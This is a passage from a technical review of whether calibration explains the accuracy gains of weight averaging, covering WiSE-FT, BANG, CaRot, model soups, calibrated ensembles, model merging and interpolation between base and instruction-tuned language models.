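That remedy is so simple because the models share no features, so the mismatched pairings in the weight average vanish. A feature that both models use would have a coefficient of (1 + λ)², which is about 10.5 at λ = √5, compared with 5 for features that only the overconfident model uses and 1 for features that only the other model uses. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models presumably share many features, so scaling and α are not interchangeable for them.

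Two other simplifications limit what the proposition can predict. It assumes that the models are equally accurate, so neither deserves extra weight, whereas the real endpoints have different strengths on ImageNet and on shifted data. It also assumes that λ is the same for every image and every distribution. The proposition still implies that reducing the fine-tuned model's scale before an equal average should raise accuracy on shifted data, and Lin and colleagues tested this on CLIP.

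### CaRot's theorem: one bound for two errors

Oh and colleagues approach the link between calibration and accuracy from another direction. Their theorem, which motivates the CaRot training method, puts the same upper limit on two quantities measured on shifted data:

calibration error ≤ R

classification error + sharpness − 1 ≤ R

where

R = calibration error on reference data + d/σ + Δ + sampling term

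Calibration error here is an average squared distance from calibrated predictions, not expected calibration error (ECE). Classification error is the Brier score. Sharpness is the average of c², where c is the fraction of inputs with label 1 among those that get the same prediction. Sharpness is high when the predictions separate the classes well.

On the right-hand side, d is the number of dimensions in the image vector. σ is the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the standardised reference inputs, and it is close to zero when some dimensions are nearly redundant. Δ is the lowest combined error that any allowed predictor could reach on both distributions. The sampling term shrinks as the reference data grow. A training method can influence the reference calibration error and σ, and CaRot tries to improve both.

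The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- There are two classes, and the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same under the shift.
- The predictor is a sum of separate functions, one for each input dimension.
- Each dimension has the same distribution in the reference and shifted data, so only the way dimensions vary together can change.
- Every pair of dimensions follows a two-dimensional normal distribution.
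- Calibration error is always greater on the shifted data than on the reference data.

Oh and colleagues argue that a linear classifier on top of an image encoder satisfies the second condition, and that very wide networks nearly satisfy the fourth. The last condition is plausible for most fine-tuned models but false for some. CaRot had a lower ECE on ImageNet-V2 (3.7%) than on ImageNet (4.7%), although ECE is a different measure.

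Even where the assumptions hold, the bound is too high to constrain the calibration error. The standardised covariance matrix has ones along its diagonal, so its singular values average 1 and the smallest is at most 1. The term d/σ is therefore at least d, which is in the hundreds for CLIP, while the calibration error cannot exceed 1. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound "seems quite loose". The proof also has a gap, although the stated bound is high enough to be true anyway. It applies the triangle inequality to squared errors, which don't obey it. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, but the squared distances from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 add up to only 0.5.

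A tighter bound wouldn't make the two errors move together either. Take two invented models for a task where half the labels are 1.

| | Calibration error | Classification error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Predicts 0.99 or 0.01 and is right 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.098 | 90% |

Switching from the upper model to the lower one makes calibration worse and classification much better, yet both models satisfy any shared upper bound above 0.25. Such a bound limits both errors but doesn't determine how one changes with the other.

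The proof derives the second inequality from the first using a standard identity, in which classification error equals calibration error plus 1 minus sharpness. (With labels of 0 and 1, the 1 should strictly be the share of positive labels, but the inequality still holds.) Moving sharpness to the left-hand side leaves the calibration error again, so the theorem does not limit classification error separately from sharpness, which is free to vary.

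A lower R alone doesn't make a model more accurate. For example, temperature scaling on reference data usually lowers the reference calibration error, and therefore R, but doesn't change accuracy on shifted data.

The theorem's more useful idea is that accuracy and calibration might have a common cause, such as more varied image features. Weight averages don't appear in the theorem, so applying this idea to interpolation would require showing that averaging the weights increases σ or lowers the reference calibration error, and that this change explains the gain in accuracy.

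### Weight averages compared with output ensembles

A third analysis, from *Model soups* (2022), contains an explicit temperature, so it might seem to connect calibration with the accuracy of a weight average. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point and called the result a soup. Ensembles that average outputs are often more accurate than their members, so the team asked when a soup performs about as well as an ensemble of the same models.

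For two endpoints, they derived an approximation for the difference in log loss:

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) × (−curvature + β² × average variance)

The curvature is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α. If the loss forms a valley between the endpoints, the curvature is positive and favours the soup. The variance measures how much the difference between the endpoints' logits varies across the classes to which the soup assigns high probability. It always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the endpoints have similar logits or when the soup assigns nearly all its probability to one class. With two classes and endpoint logit gaps that differ by 4, for example, the variance is 4 when the soup's confidence is 50%, 1.4 at 90% and 0.16 at 99%.

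The factor β multiplies all the logits, so it is the inverse of a temperature. The team fitted it when they tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP ViT-B/32 models, some of which consisted of a fine-tuned model and its own starting weights, as in WiSE-FT. For each pair, each of 11 values of α and each of six test sets, they chose the β that gave the soup the lowest log loss on that same test set. This uses labels from the shifted data, so it is useful for analysis but a user could not do it in practice.

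With the fitted β, and without the models trained at the highest learning rate, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the actual differences in both log loss and error rate. With β fixed at 1, the formula was far worse at predicting the difference in error rate. β changes the log loss of the soup and the ensemble but not their error rates, so this result isn't evidence that calibration matters for accuracy. A few very confident mistakes can give an overconfident model a high log loss even if its error rate is low. Calibration reduces this effect, which makes log loss a better stand-in for the error rate.

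For the same reason, the presence of the soup's confidence in the formula does not mean that models should be made more confident. Raising β above its fitted value would increase confidence without changing any prediction.

The analysis doesn't test Proposition 4 either. Each comparison applies a single β to both the soup and the ensemble, which leaves the relative scale of the endpoints unchanged. If one endpoint is overconfident, it can dominate both averages, and the difference between them might be small even though both are less accurate than they could be.

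The paper's exact expression for the difference in logits agrees with the linear case above. The soup and the ensemble differ only because the logits change nonlinearly as the weights move from one endpoint to the other. When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the logits change linearly, so the two are the same.

However, similar accuracy doesn't imply similar calibration. Wortsman and colleagues also compared a soup and an ensemble of 20 models that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble improved calibration, but the soup did not have the same effect, which they list as a limitation of soups. Theories about why output ensembles are well calibrated therefore don't automatically apply to weight averages.

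## Experiments that change confidence and watch accuracy

Lin and colleagues tested Proposition 4 on CLIP by making the fine-tuned model less confident before averaging. They call the method BANG, short for balanced averaging.

### BANG

BANG changes the fine-tuning and then averages the weights as usual. It uses one or both of two standard training techniques:

- Label smoothing, at a level of 0.10, asks for a probability of 0.9 on the right class instead of 1, so widening the gaps between logits eventually stops paying off.
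- Mixup blends pairs of training images along with their labels. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat gets the label 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, which teaches the network not to be fully confident about every image.

The team fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for ten epochs. Both techniques brought the fine-tuned model's confidence closer to its accuracy, on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets. The table gives average accuracy on the five shifted datasets, in percent.

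| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model | Average with zero-shot model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (WiSE-FT) | 53.8 | 63.0 | 9.2 |
| Label smoothing | 54.3 | 63.9 | 9.6 |
| Mixup | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Both | 56.6 | 64.9 | 8.3 |

With both techniques, BANG beat WiSE-FT by 1.9 points. But Mixup made the fine-tuned model 3 points more accurate before averaging, and averaging then added less than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. The Mixup average may be better only because the fine-tuned model in it is more accurate.

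Lin and colleagues also tried flipping, rotating and recolouring the training images. None of these reduced overconfidence, and the resulting averages reached only 63.1% to 63.4% accuracy. Varying the training images is therefore not enough to produce BANG's gain. However, none of the three changes improved the fine-tuned model by more than 0.4 points, so these results don't show how much a better fine-tuned model would help the average.

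Label smoothing is easier to interpret. Models fine-tuned with smoothing levels of 0.05 and 0.20 got 53.6% and 53.7%, slightly worse than after ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging their weights with the zero-shot model's gave 63.6% and 63.4%, about half a point higher than without smoothing. The fine-tuned models' own accuracy can't explain that gain. This is the paper's best evidence that lower confidence helps, although the effect is small and the team reports no repeated runs.

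The gain was also uneven. These are the changes in accuracy, in points, from smoothing at the 0.10 level.

| Test set | Fine-tuned model | Average with zero-shot model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| ImageNet-R | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-A | +1.6 | +3.0 |
| ImageNet Sketch | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| ObjectNet | +1.5 | +1.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. ImageNet-A fits the theory well, since the fine-tuned model was most overconfident there and the average gained more than the fine-tuned model did. Sketches fit less well. Smoothing did not improve the average on them, though there should have been plenty of overconfidence to fix, since Oh and colleagues found an ECE of 25% on sketches for an ordinary fine-tuned model of the same architecture.

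### Rescaling the fine-tuned model without retraining

Lin and colleagues ran two controls with the ordinary fine-tuned model to separate the effect of calibration from that of better fine-tuning. In the first, they averaged the image encoders equally and reduced the fine-tuned model's share only in the last layer. In the second, they reduced its share in every layer. For both controls, they tried shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and kept the best for each shifted dataset.

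| Method | Average accuracy on shifted data (%) |
|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | 63.0 |
| Smaller share in the last layer | 63.0 |
| Smaller share in every layer | 64.1 |
| BANG with both techniques | 64.9 |

The last-layer control comes closest to testing confidence alone. Giving the fine-tuned classifier a share of α in the average produces the same predictions as dividing that classifier by (1 − α)/α and then averaging equally. Shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 therefore correspond to temperatures of 1.5, 2.3 and 4. Dividing by a temperature didn't help, even with the best temperature for each test set.

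Lin and colleagues blame the imbalance that remains in the lower layers. If they are right, the scale of the fine-tuned features inside the network causes the harm, and overconfident outputs are at most another effect of that scale.

The other control, which is ordinary WiSE-FT with a different α, did raise accuracy, by 1.1 points. The paper attributes this gain to scaling down an overconfident model, but lowering α reduces the influence of everything the model learned in fine-tuning, including its features and mistakes as well as its confidence. The search for α also used test-set labels and included α = 0.5, so it could hardly have produced a result below the original 63.0%.

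This control shows that 0.5 was not the best α for every dataset, but it provides little evidence about calibration. Choosing α for each dataset gave slightly higher accuracy than label smoothing did at a fixed α, and required no retraining. Lin and colleagues don't report BANG with α chosen this way, so some of BANG's advantage might disappear in a fair comparison.

The zero-shot model and the averaged model were right, and the fine-tuned model wrong, on 10.6% of the shifted images for WiSE-FT and 13.4% for BANG. In WiSE-FT, the fine-tuned model's preference for a wrong class tended to outweigh the zero-shot model's preference for the right one, while in BANG the zero-shot model's preference tended to be stronger.

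This is the pattern to expect from Proposition 4. But the count rose by 2.8 points while overall accuracy rose by 1.9, so BANG must have lost about 0.9 points on other images. A lower α would also give the zero-shot model more influence, with similar gains and losses, so the count isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Averaging models with similar confidence

In *Model soups*, a soup of models that differed only in their random seeds was more accurate than the individual models but no better calibrated. Wortsman and colleagues also temperature-scaled each model before averaging, and this did not change accuracy.

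This doesn't refute Lin and colleagues, because there was probably no imbalance to correct. Models with the same training recipe should have similar logit scales and need similar temperatures. Calibrating them therefore divides each model's last layer by about the same number, which changes the average's confidence but not its predictions. A fair test would need models with very different confidence, such as a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version.

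The experiment shows that weight averaging can raise accuracy without improving calibration. CaRot found the same when interpolating zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. Better calibration therefore can't explain the accuracy gains in these cases.

### Making a single model less confident

Oh and colleagues' experiments with CaRot suggest that label smoothing doesn't make fine-tuned models much more accurate on shifted data. If it did, BANG's gain might have nothing to do with averaging. The table shows the calibration errors given earlier alongside the models' accuracy, both as percentages averaged over the five shifted datasets.

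| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.5 | 18.0 |
| Label smoothing | 59.6 | 12.6 |
| Self-distillation | 62.6 | 7.9 |

Label smoothing removed almost a third of the calibration error but changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, and by no more than about 0.3 points on any single dataset. So better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate.

Self-distillation improved both calibration and accuracy. Both gains may come from imitating an average that starts from zero-shot CLIP, which would preserve more of what CLIP learned in pretraining. The accuracy results support this explanation. The largest gain by far, 5.9 points, was on ImageNet-R, where the zero-shot model is much more accurate than the version trained with neither technique.

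They did not keep improving at the same rate, however. The team also varied how strongly training pushed the model to imitate the average.

| Strength of self-distillation | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.4 | 13.8 |
| 1.0 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 62.3 | 7.7 |
| 2.0 | 62.5 | 7.8 |

As strength increased from 1.0 to 1.5, ECE fell by 2.3 points while accuracy barely changed. At 2.0, accuracy rose slightly and ECE did not improve. Accuracy and ECE therefore don't change in a constant ratio, even though the changes share a source.

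None of these results comes from averaging a label-smoothed model with the zero-shot one, so they don't settle Lin and colleagues' narrower claim that a less confident model is better to average with.

### Calibrating models before averaging their outputs

The clearest evidence that confidence can affect accuracy comes from output ensembles. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) paired a "standard" model, usually more accurate on reference data, with a "robust" one, usually more accurate on shifted data. The pairs included fine-tuned CLIP with zero-shot CLIP, and a fully fine-tuned network with one that had only its last layer trained.

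The team gave each model a temperature that made its mean confidence match its accuracy on reference data, then averaged the two models' probabilities. They used no shifted data. The temperatures don't change either model's predicted classes, so any change in the ensemble's accuracy must come from how the two models combine.

The tests covered 14 shifts, of which eleven were natural, such as satellite images from new regions. The other three reversed a misleading clue. In one, most waterbirds in the training images appeared against water, and the test focused on groups where the background pointed to the wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy on shifted data, in percent.

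| Model | 11 natural shifts | All 14 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| Robust | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Equal average, uncalibrated | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Weighted average, tuned for reference accuracy | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Equal average, calibrated | 74.5 | 74.7 |

Calibration raised the equal average's accuracy by 1.6 points over all 14 shifts and by 1.1 over the natural ones. Most of the gain on natural shifts came from DomainNet, where accuracy rose from 78.7% to 86.1%. The two DomainNet models differed greatly in quality, so accuracy depended heavily on how much influence each had. The overall averages imply a mean gain of only about 0.3 points on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and a set of wildlife photographs.

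Wortsman and colleagues reply in the WiSE-FT paper that output ensembles can reduce the trade-off between reference and shifted accuracy even without calibration. The results above support this claim, since the uncalibrated average beat both models on natural shifts. Calibration roughly doubled its lead over the robust model on those shifts, from 1.1 to 2.2 points.

Calibration was a better guide than accuracy on reference data for choosing how to weight the two models. Tuning the weights for reference accuracy tends to favour the standard model, which is often the wrong choice once the data shift. With CLIP on ImageNet-R, the tuned average of logits reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for an equal average of logits and 77.5% for the zero-shot model alone. An equal average of probabilities also reached 77.5%. One reason could be that probabilities, unlike logits, cannot exceed 1,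 which limits how much one very confident model can outweigh the other.

The gains did not require good calibration on shifted data. After temperature scaling, average ECE rose from 1.6% on reference data to 11.3% on shifted data for the standard models, and from 2.3% to 6.8% for the robust ones. Kumar and colleagues explain that a shift could make both models' logits too large by the same factor. Each model would then be overconfident, but the relative scale of their logits would still be right. Dividing both models' logits by that factor would improve calibration without changing the ensemble's answers.

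The less accurate model can even have the higher average confidence. On satellite data from Africa, the calibrated standard model was 6 points more confident than the robust one but about 5 points less accurate. The ensemble still reached 60.8% accuracy, slightly above the robust model's 60.4%, because the balance between the models varied from input to input.

The theory also predicts that calibration won't be enough when a misleading clue reverses, because the standard model then makes wrong predictions with high confidence. In that case, the ensemble's accuracy should fall between those of the two models. It did on all three artificial shifts, although calibration still improved accuracy by more than 3 points over the uncalibrated average.

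These experiments establish that confidence affects accuracy in some output ensembles, but they don't establish this for WiSE-FT, which averages weights. Temperature scaling changes the models' outputs, which are all that an output ensemble combines. In a weight average, it changes only the last layer, and Lin and colleagues found no benefit from that in their last-layer control.

### When higher confidence helps

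A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 separately on eight image-classification tasks, then merged the eight models into one. They used several merging methods, including task arithmetic, which scales the change in weights from each fine-tuning run and adds all eight to the pretrained weights.

With ordinary labels, the separate models averaged 89.9% accuracy on their own tasks, and the merged model averaged 70.4%. Label smoothing left the separate models at 89.8% but reduced the merged model to 51.0%, barely above CLIP's 47.3% without fine-tuning. It also reduced accuracy with other merging methods and with a larger model, ViT-L/14, which fell from 84.0% to 66.9% when merged with task arithmetic.

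The team then made the smoothed models more confident. They trained each one to reproduce its original predictions on unlabelled images, but divided the new model's logits by a higher temperature while training. To match the original probabilities, the new model had to produce larger logits, which made it more confident once the team removed the temperature. Accuracy after merging recovered from 51.0% to 63.6%. Yoshida and colleagues recommend making models overconfident before merging and calibrating the result afterwards, which is almost the reverse of BANG.

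The two findings may be compatible. In the eight-task merge, each model has its own list of classes, and the weight changes from the other seven tasks act partly as interference. A model with wide gaps between its logits can tolerate more interference before its answers change. In WiSE-FT, both models choose among the same classes, so wide gaps let the fine-tuned model override a correct answer from the zero-shot model. Yoshida and colleagues also smoothed all eight models, so they tested low confidence in general rather than a difference in confidence between models.

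They tested a different kind of imbalance separately. Fine-tuning one of the eight models with ten times the usual learning rate moved its weights five to seven times as far, and merged accuracy fell from 70.4% to an average of 63.6%. Shrinking the larger change worked better than stretching the smaller ones. For WiSE-FT, shrinking the fine-tuning change is exactly the same as lowering α, because the interpolated weights are

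zero-shot weights + α × (fine-tuned weights − zero-shot weights)

This supports the idea that scale matters inside the network, but it again makes scale hard to separate from the choice of α.

The same retraining method could provide the missing test of BANG. One could retrain a copy of a fine-tuned CLIP model to give the same answers with less confidence, then average each version separately with the zero-shot model at every α. If the less confident version reached a higher peak accuracy, α alone could not explain the gain. One should also measure how far retraining moved the weights, since that could affect the average too.

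### A gain in accuracy that rescaling cannot explain

Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (*BUMP*, 2026) found a case in which weight averaging changes the scale of the logits and raises accuracy, but the change in scale can't explain the gain in accuracy. They trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then reordered the neurons of the second network in each pair to match the first. This reordering makes averaging possible and doesn't change what either network computes.

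For networks 16 times the usual width, moving the weights 10% of the way towards the partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 points. The new logits were almost a constant multiple of the original ones. An exact multiple would leave every prediction unchanged, so the accuracy gain must come from the small deviations from an exact multiple.

The accuracy gain seems to depend on something the other network has learned, because other small changes to the weights did not produce it. Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction left accuracy essentially unchanged. When Kiss and colleagues reversed the direction of movement for a random half of the weights, accuracy fell by 0.08 points.

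These are small networks trained from scratch, and the gain is tiny compared with those in WiSE-FT. But the result is a warning for studies of CLIP that a change in overall confidence can be the most visible effect of averaging and still be unrelated to the improvement in accuracy.

### What each experiment rules out

The experiments test different claims about cause, and several results that seem to conflict are answers to different questions.

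| Experiment | What it rules out, in the setting tested |
|---|---|
| BANG with label smoothing | If its half-point gains are reliable, that the average improves only because the fine-tuned model is more accurate |
| BANG's last-layer control | That rescaling the fine-tuned classifier is enough to improve WiSE-FT |
| BANG's whole-network control | Nothing about calibration, because it only changes α |
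| Soups of models with different seeds | That weight averaging must improve calibration in order to improve accuracy |
| Label smoothing in the CaRot experiments | That lower calibration error by itself makes a model more accurate |
| Calibrated output ensembles | That the original models' confidence never affects the accuracy of their average |
| Merging eight label-smoothed models | That less confident models always combine better |
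| BUMP | That rescaling the logits explains the gain in accuracy |

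## Interpolating base and instruction-tuned language models

The fullest measurements of calibration between two endpoints come from language models. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) interpolated between base models, which are trained only to predict text, and instruction-tuned versions, which the same developers trained further to follow requests and avoid harmful answers. The base model corresponds to the zero-shot model, and the instruction-tuned version corresponds to the fine-tuned model. Hu and colleagues write the mixing coefficient α as λ.

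### Turning a language model into a classifier

A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To use it as a classifier, researchers prompt it with a question and lettered options, followed by "Answer:", and keep only the logits for the letters. A softmax over these logits gives each option a probability, and the most probable letter is the prediction.

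Hu and colleagues measured ECE on MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 fields, each with up to ten options), GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (23 reasoning tasks). They measured only accuracy on IFEval (whether a response obeys instructions such as a minimum length) and on hard problems from MATH (competition mathematics).

Their main results use spherical interpolation. If one pictures each set of weights as an arrow, the ordinary average of two equally long arrows is shorter than either, unless they point the same way. Spherical interpolation swings from one arrow to the other and keeps the length. With an angle ω between them,

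θ(α) = [sin((1 − α)ω) / sin ω] · θ₀ + [sin(αω) / sin ω] · θ₁

With spherical interpolation, the midpoint of two vectors 90° apart takes 0.71 of each, instead of the 0.5 used in an ordinary average. At 10° it takes 0.502. The choice of method made little difference to calibration here. For Google's Gemma-3-12B at α = 0.5, ECE on MMLU-Pro was 26.5% with spherical interpolation and 26.6% with the ordinary average.

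### What instruction tuning does to confidence

Instruction tuning raised Gemma-3-12B's ECE on MMLU-Pro from 2.4% to 53.3%, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. Across the Gemma and Qwen models that Hu and colleagues tested, ECE was 2% to 7% for the base models and 33% to 66% for the tuned ones, although accuracy never changed by more than 3 points. On GPQA, mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while accuracy stayed near a third. Fine-tuned CLIP's gap between confidence and accuracy was only about half as large on ImageNet-A, its worst case.

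Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same effect on MMLU, an easier test with four options. Across six models, tuning added 13.1 points of ECE and 3.7 points of accuracy. Their ECE covers the probabilities of all four options, so it isn't comparable with Hu's. Using the chat template, the formatting that separates a user's message from the model's reply, added another 2.7 points of ECE.

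### Calibration along the path

These are the results for Gemma-3-12B with spherical interpolation, in percent.

| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 2.4 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 7.9 | 20.9 | 23.8 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 17.3 | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 26.5 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 55.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
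| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 53.3 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaks in the middle, as it often does for image classifiers, but ECE rises almost linearly as the tuned model's weight increases. The equal mixture has half the tuned model's ECE and is 4.3 points more accurate. If both models are overconfident in every bin, higher accuracy accounts for only 4.3 points of the 26.8-point drop in ECE, and lower confidence accounts for the rest. For CLIP, the two contributed about equally.

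The equal mixture is much worse at following instructions, though, and loses 13 points on MATH. A user who wants an assistant would be unlikely to accept these losses in exchange for better calibration on multiple-choice questions.

The same problem affects the results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where interpolation seems to do best.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Base | 31.5 | 5.8 |
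| GPQA | Interpolated, α = 0.7 | 33.0 | 6.5 |
| GPQA | Tuned | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| BBH | Base | 46.5 | 2.5 |
| BBH | Interpolated, α = 0.9 | 51.0 | 7.4 |
| BBH | Tuned | 50.7 | 19.8 |

Both interpolated models beat the tuned one on accuracy and ECE. But the tuned model scored 73.0% on IFEval, against 28.8% at α = 0.7 and 39.2% at α = 0.9. The accuracy gains are also uncertain, because GPQA has only a few hundred questions, the BBH gain is 0.3 points, and these values of α are the ones that scored best on the test itself.

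The trade-off was better for Gemma-3-27B. At α = 0.9, the interpolated model's ECE on MMLU-Pro was 34.1%, compared with 47.8% for the tuned model, and its accuracy was 2 points higher. It lost only 3 points on IFEval and none on MATH.

Moving the weights slightly from the base model towards the instruction-tuned model can improve on the base model's calibration. Gemma-3-27B's ECE on BBH fell from 4.9% at α = 0 to 1.5% at α = 0.1, then rose at higher α. ECE may dip similarly for image classifiers.

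None of these benchmarks is a shifted version of the instruction-tuning data, which covers many kinds of request. The results therefore include no comparison like the one between ImageNet and sketches, and can't show whether interpolation reduces the loss of calibration under distribution shift.

### A suspicious jump

On GPQA, ECE rose abruptly near the tuned end of the path. Llama's rose only from 5.8% at α = 0 to 8.0% at α = 0.9, then jumped to 32.0% at α = 1. For Gemma-3-12B, Hu and colleagues also extrapolated past the tuned model. Its ECE rose 4.8 points from α = 0.8 to 0.9, 12.6 points from 0.9 to 1, and only 2.5 points from 1 to 1.1.

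Calibration could change that abruptly, but a difference in testing would produce the same pattern. The tuned model may have received the chat template when the interpolated ones didn't, and Hu and colleagues don't report which models received it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template's average effect was too small to explain the whole jump, though it might be larger on other benchmarks.

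Other results also suggest uneven testing. At α = 0.8, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.0% on IFEval with spherical interpolation and 36.4% with the ordinary average, although the two versions were almost equally accurate on MMLU-Pro.

Evaluating the tuned model with exactly the same procedure as the interpolated ones, and testing a few values of α between 0.9 and 1, would settle this. Until then, it's safer to compare interpolated models with each other than with the tuned model. Gemma-3-12B's ECE on MMLU-Pro still falls from 43.0% at α = 0.9 to 26.5% at α = 0.5, so interpolation clearly affects calibration there. But nearly all of Llama's improvement on GPQA occurs between α = 1 and α = 0.9, the step that is in doubt.

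### Do larger models gain more?

Hu and colleagues report that interpolation becomes more effective as models grow. On MMLU-Pro, the best interpolated Gemma beat the tuned model by less than 1 point at 4 billion parameters and by more than 4 points at 12 and 27 billion. But tuning had made the two larger models less accurate than their base versions. Compared with those base versions, the gains were about 2 and 2.5 points, so the benefit grew less with size than the comparison with the tuned models suggests.

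The Qwen models don't follow this pattern. Their largest gains over the tuned model were about 1 point at 1.5 billion parameters, 5 points at 3 billion and 3 points at 7 billion. The best α also varied, from 0.4 for Gemma-3-12B to 0.9 for Qwen2.5-3B, although Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a default.

Larger models didn't recover more of their calibration either. At α = 0.5, interpolation closed 60%, 53% and 59% of the ECE gap between the tuned and base versions of the three Gemma models, from smallest to largest.

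### Against temperature scaling

Hu and colleagues argue that temperature scaling can't raise accuracy, needs labelled examples for each task, and can't improve open-ended writing. However, they don't report ECE for a temperature-scaled instruction-tuned model, so their results can't show that interpolation calibrates better than fitting a single temperature.

Temperature scaling works well on tuned language models. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures with labelled MMLU questions. ECE fell from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 23.8% to 5.2% (a 78% reduction) for Gemma-3-27B. An equal mixture of the base and instruction-tuned models reduced the same Gemma model's ECE by 54% on the harder MMLU-Pro.

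*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method from the same group that chooses the temperature without labels, by bringing the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. It uses only questions on which the two models agree. If the base model prefers A and the tuned model prefers B, the base model's low probability for B is little evidence of whether the tuned model is right, and matching it would push the temperature too high.

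For Gemma-3-12B, this method reduced average ECE over the 57 MMLU subjects from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperatures fitted on the small labelled sets for each subject gave 9.7%. Anyone who can interpolate already has both models, so this method is a natural alternative to interpolation. It also preserves the tuned model's ability to follow instructions.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct comparison in *EpiCaR*. They trained six Llama and Qwen models on the models' own correct solutions to MATH problems, a method called STaR, and interpolated each with its base version. To measure confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The table gives ECE in percent at the α they judged best for each model.

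| Model | Tuned | Interpolated | Tuned, temperature-scaled | Interpolated, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 83.8 | 83.8 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3-3B | 38.2 | 37.7 | 34.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.4 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 12.4 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.3 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 16.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17.9 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration far more than interpolation did. Once both models had been scaled, interpolation improved calibration in two cases, made no difference in two and worsened it in two. Temperature scaling cannot fix some of the remaining errors, because it can lower a confident "yes" to 50% but no further, and Llama-3-1B was right less than 4% of the time.

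This is a weak test of what Hu and colleagues found, because STaR had barely affected calibration in most of these models. Qwen-3-4B is the informative case, since training raised its ECE from 9.3% to 27.3%. Interpolation reversed this increase gradually, with no jump near α = 1. An α of 0.2 lowered ECE to 10.2%, but accuracy fell from 43.2% to 41.8%. Temperature scaling lowered ECE only to 15.4%, but with no loss of accuracy. Interpolation also did not reliably improve how the models ranked their answers. AUROC rose from 0.765 to 0.784 for Qwen-3-4B but fell from 0.570 to 0.555 for Llama-3-8B.

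### Sampling several answers

Interpolation has a clearer advantage when a model writes several solutions to the same problem. In this setting, raising the temperature makes the model's word choices more varied, which does change its answers.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, applied WiSE-FT to an early and a late stage of fine-tuning on mathematics. They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves each attempt at a problem with probability ρ, then

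Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both average 50% on a single attempt. With four attempts at each problem, the first model still averages 50%, but the second reaches 94%.

Longer fine-tuning made Dang's models more like the first of these. Interpolation raised accuracy on single attempts and spread success more evenly over the problems. Raising the temperature also spread success more evenly, but it lowered single-attempt accuracy. This difference is good evidence that averaging weights does more than soften probabilities, although Dang and colleagues didn't measure ECE.

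Hu and colleagues likewise found that some mixtures of base and tuned models produced more varied text while keeping quality high. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) joined the tuned model's lower layers to the base model's upper ones. In most of their tests, this balanced diversity and quality better than adjusting the temperature did. Their method doesn't average weights, and they didn't measure calibration.

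### The geometric explanation

Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves a model into a sharp minimum, a set of weights where the training loss is low but rises quickly if the weights change slightly. They associate sharp minima with overconfidence and suggest that the base model lies in a broader, flatter region. Interpolation would then move the weights towards that region without crossing a barrier of high loss.

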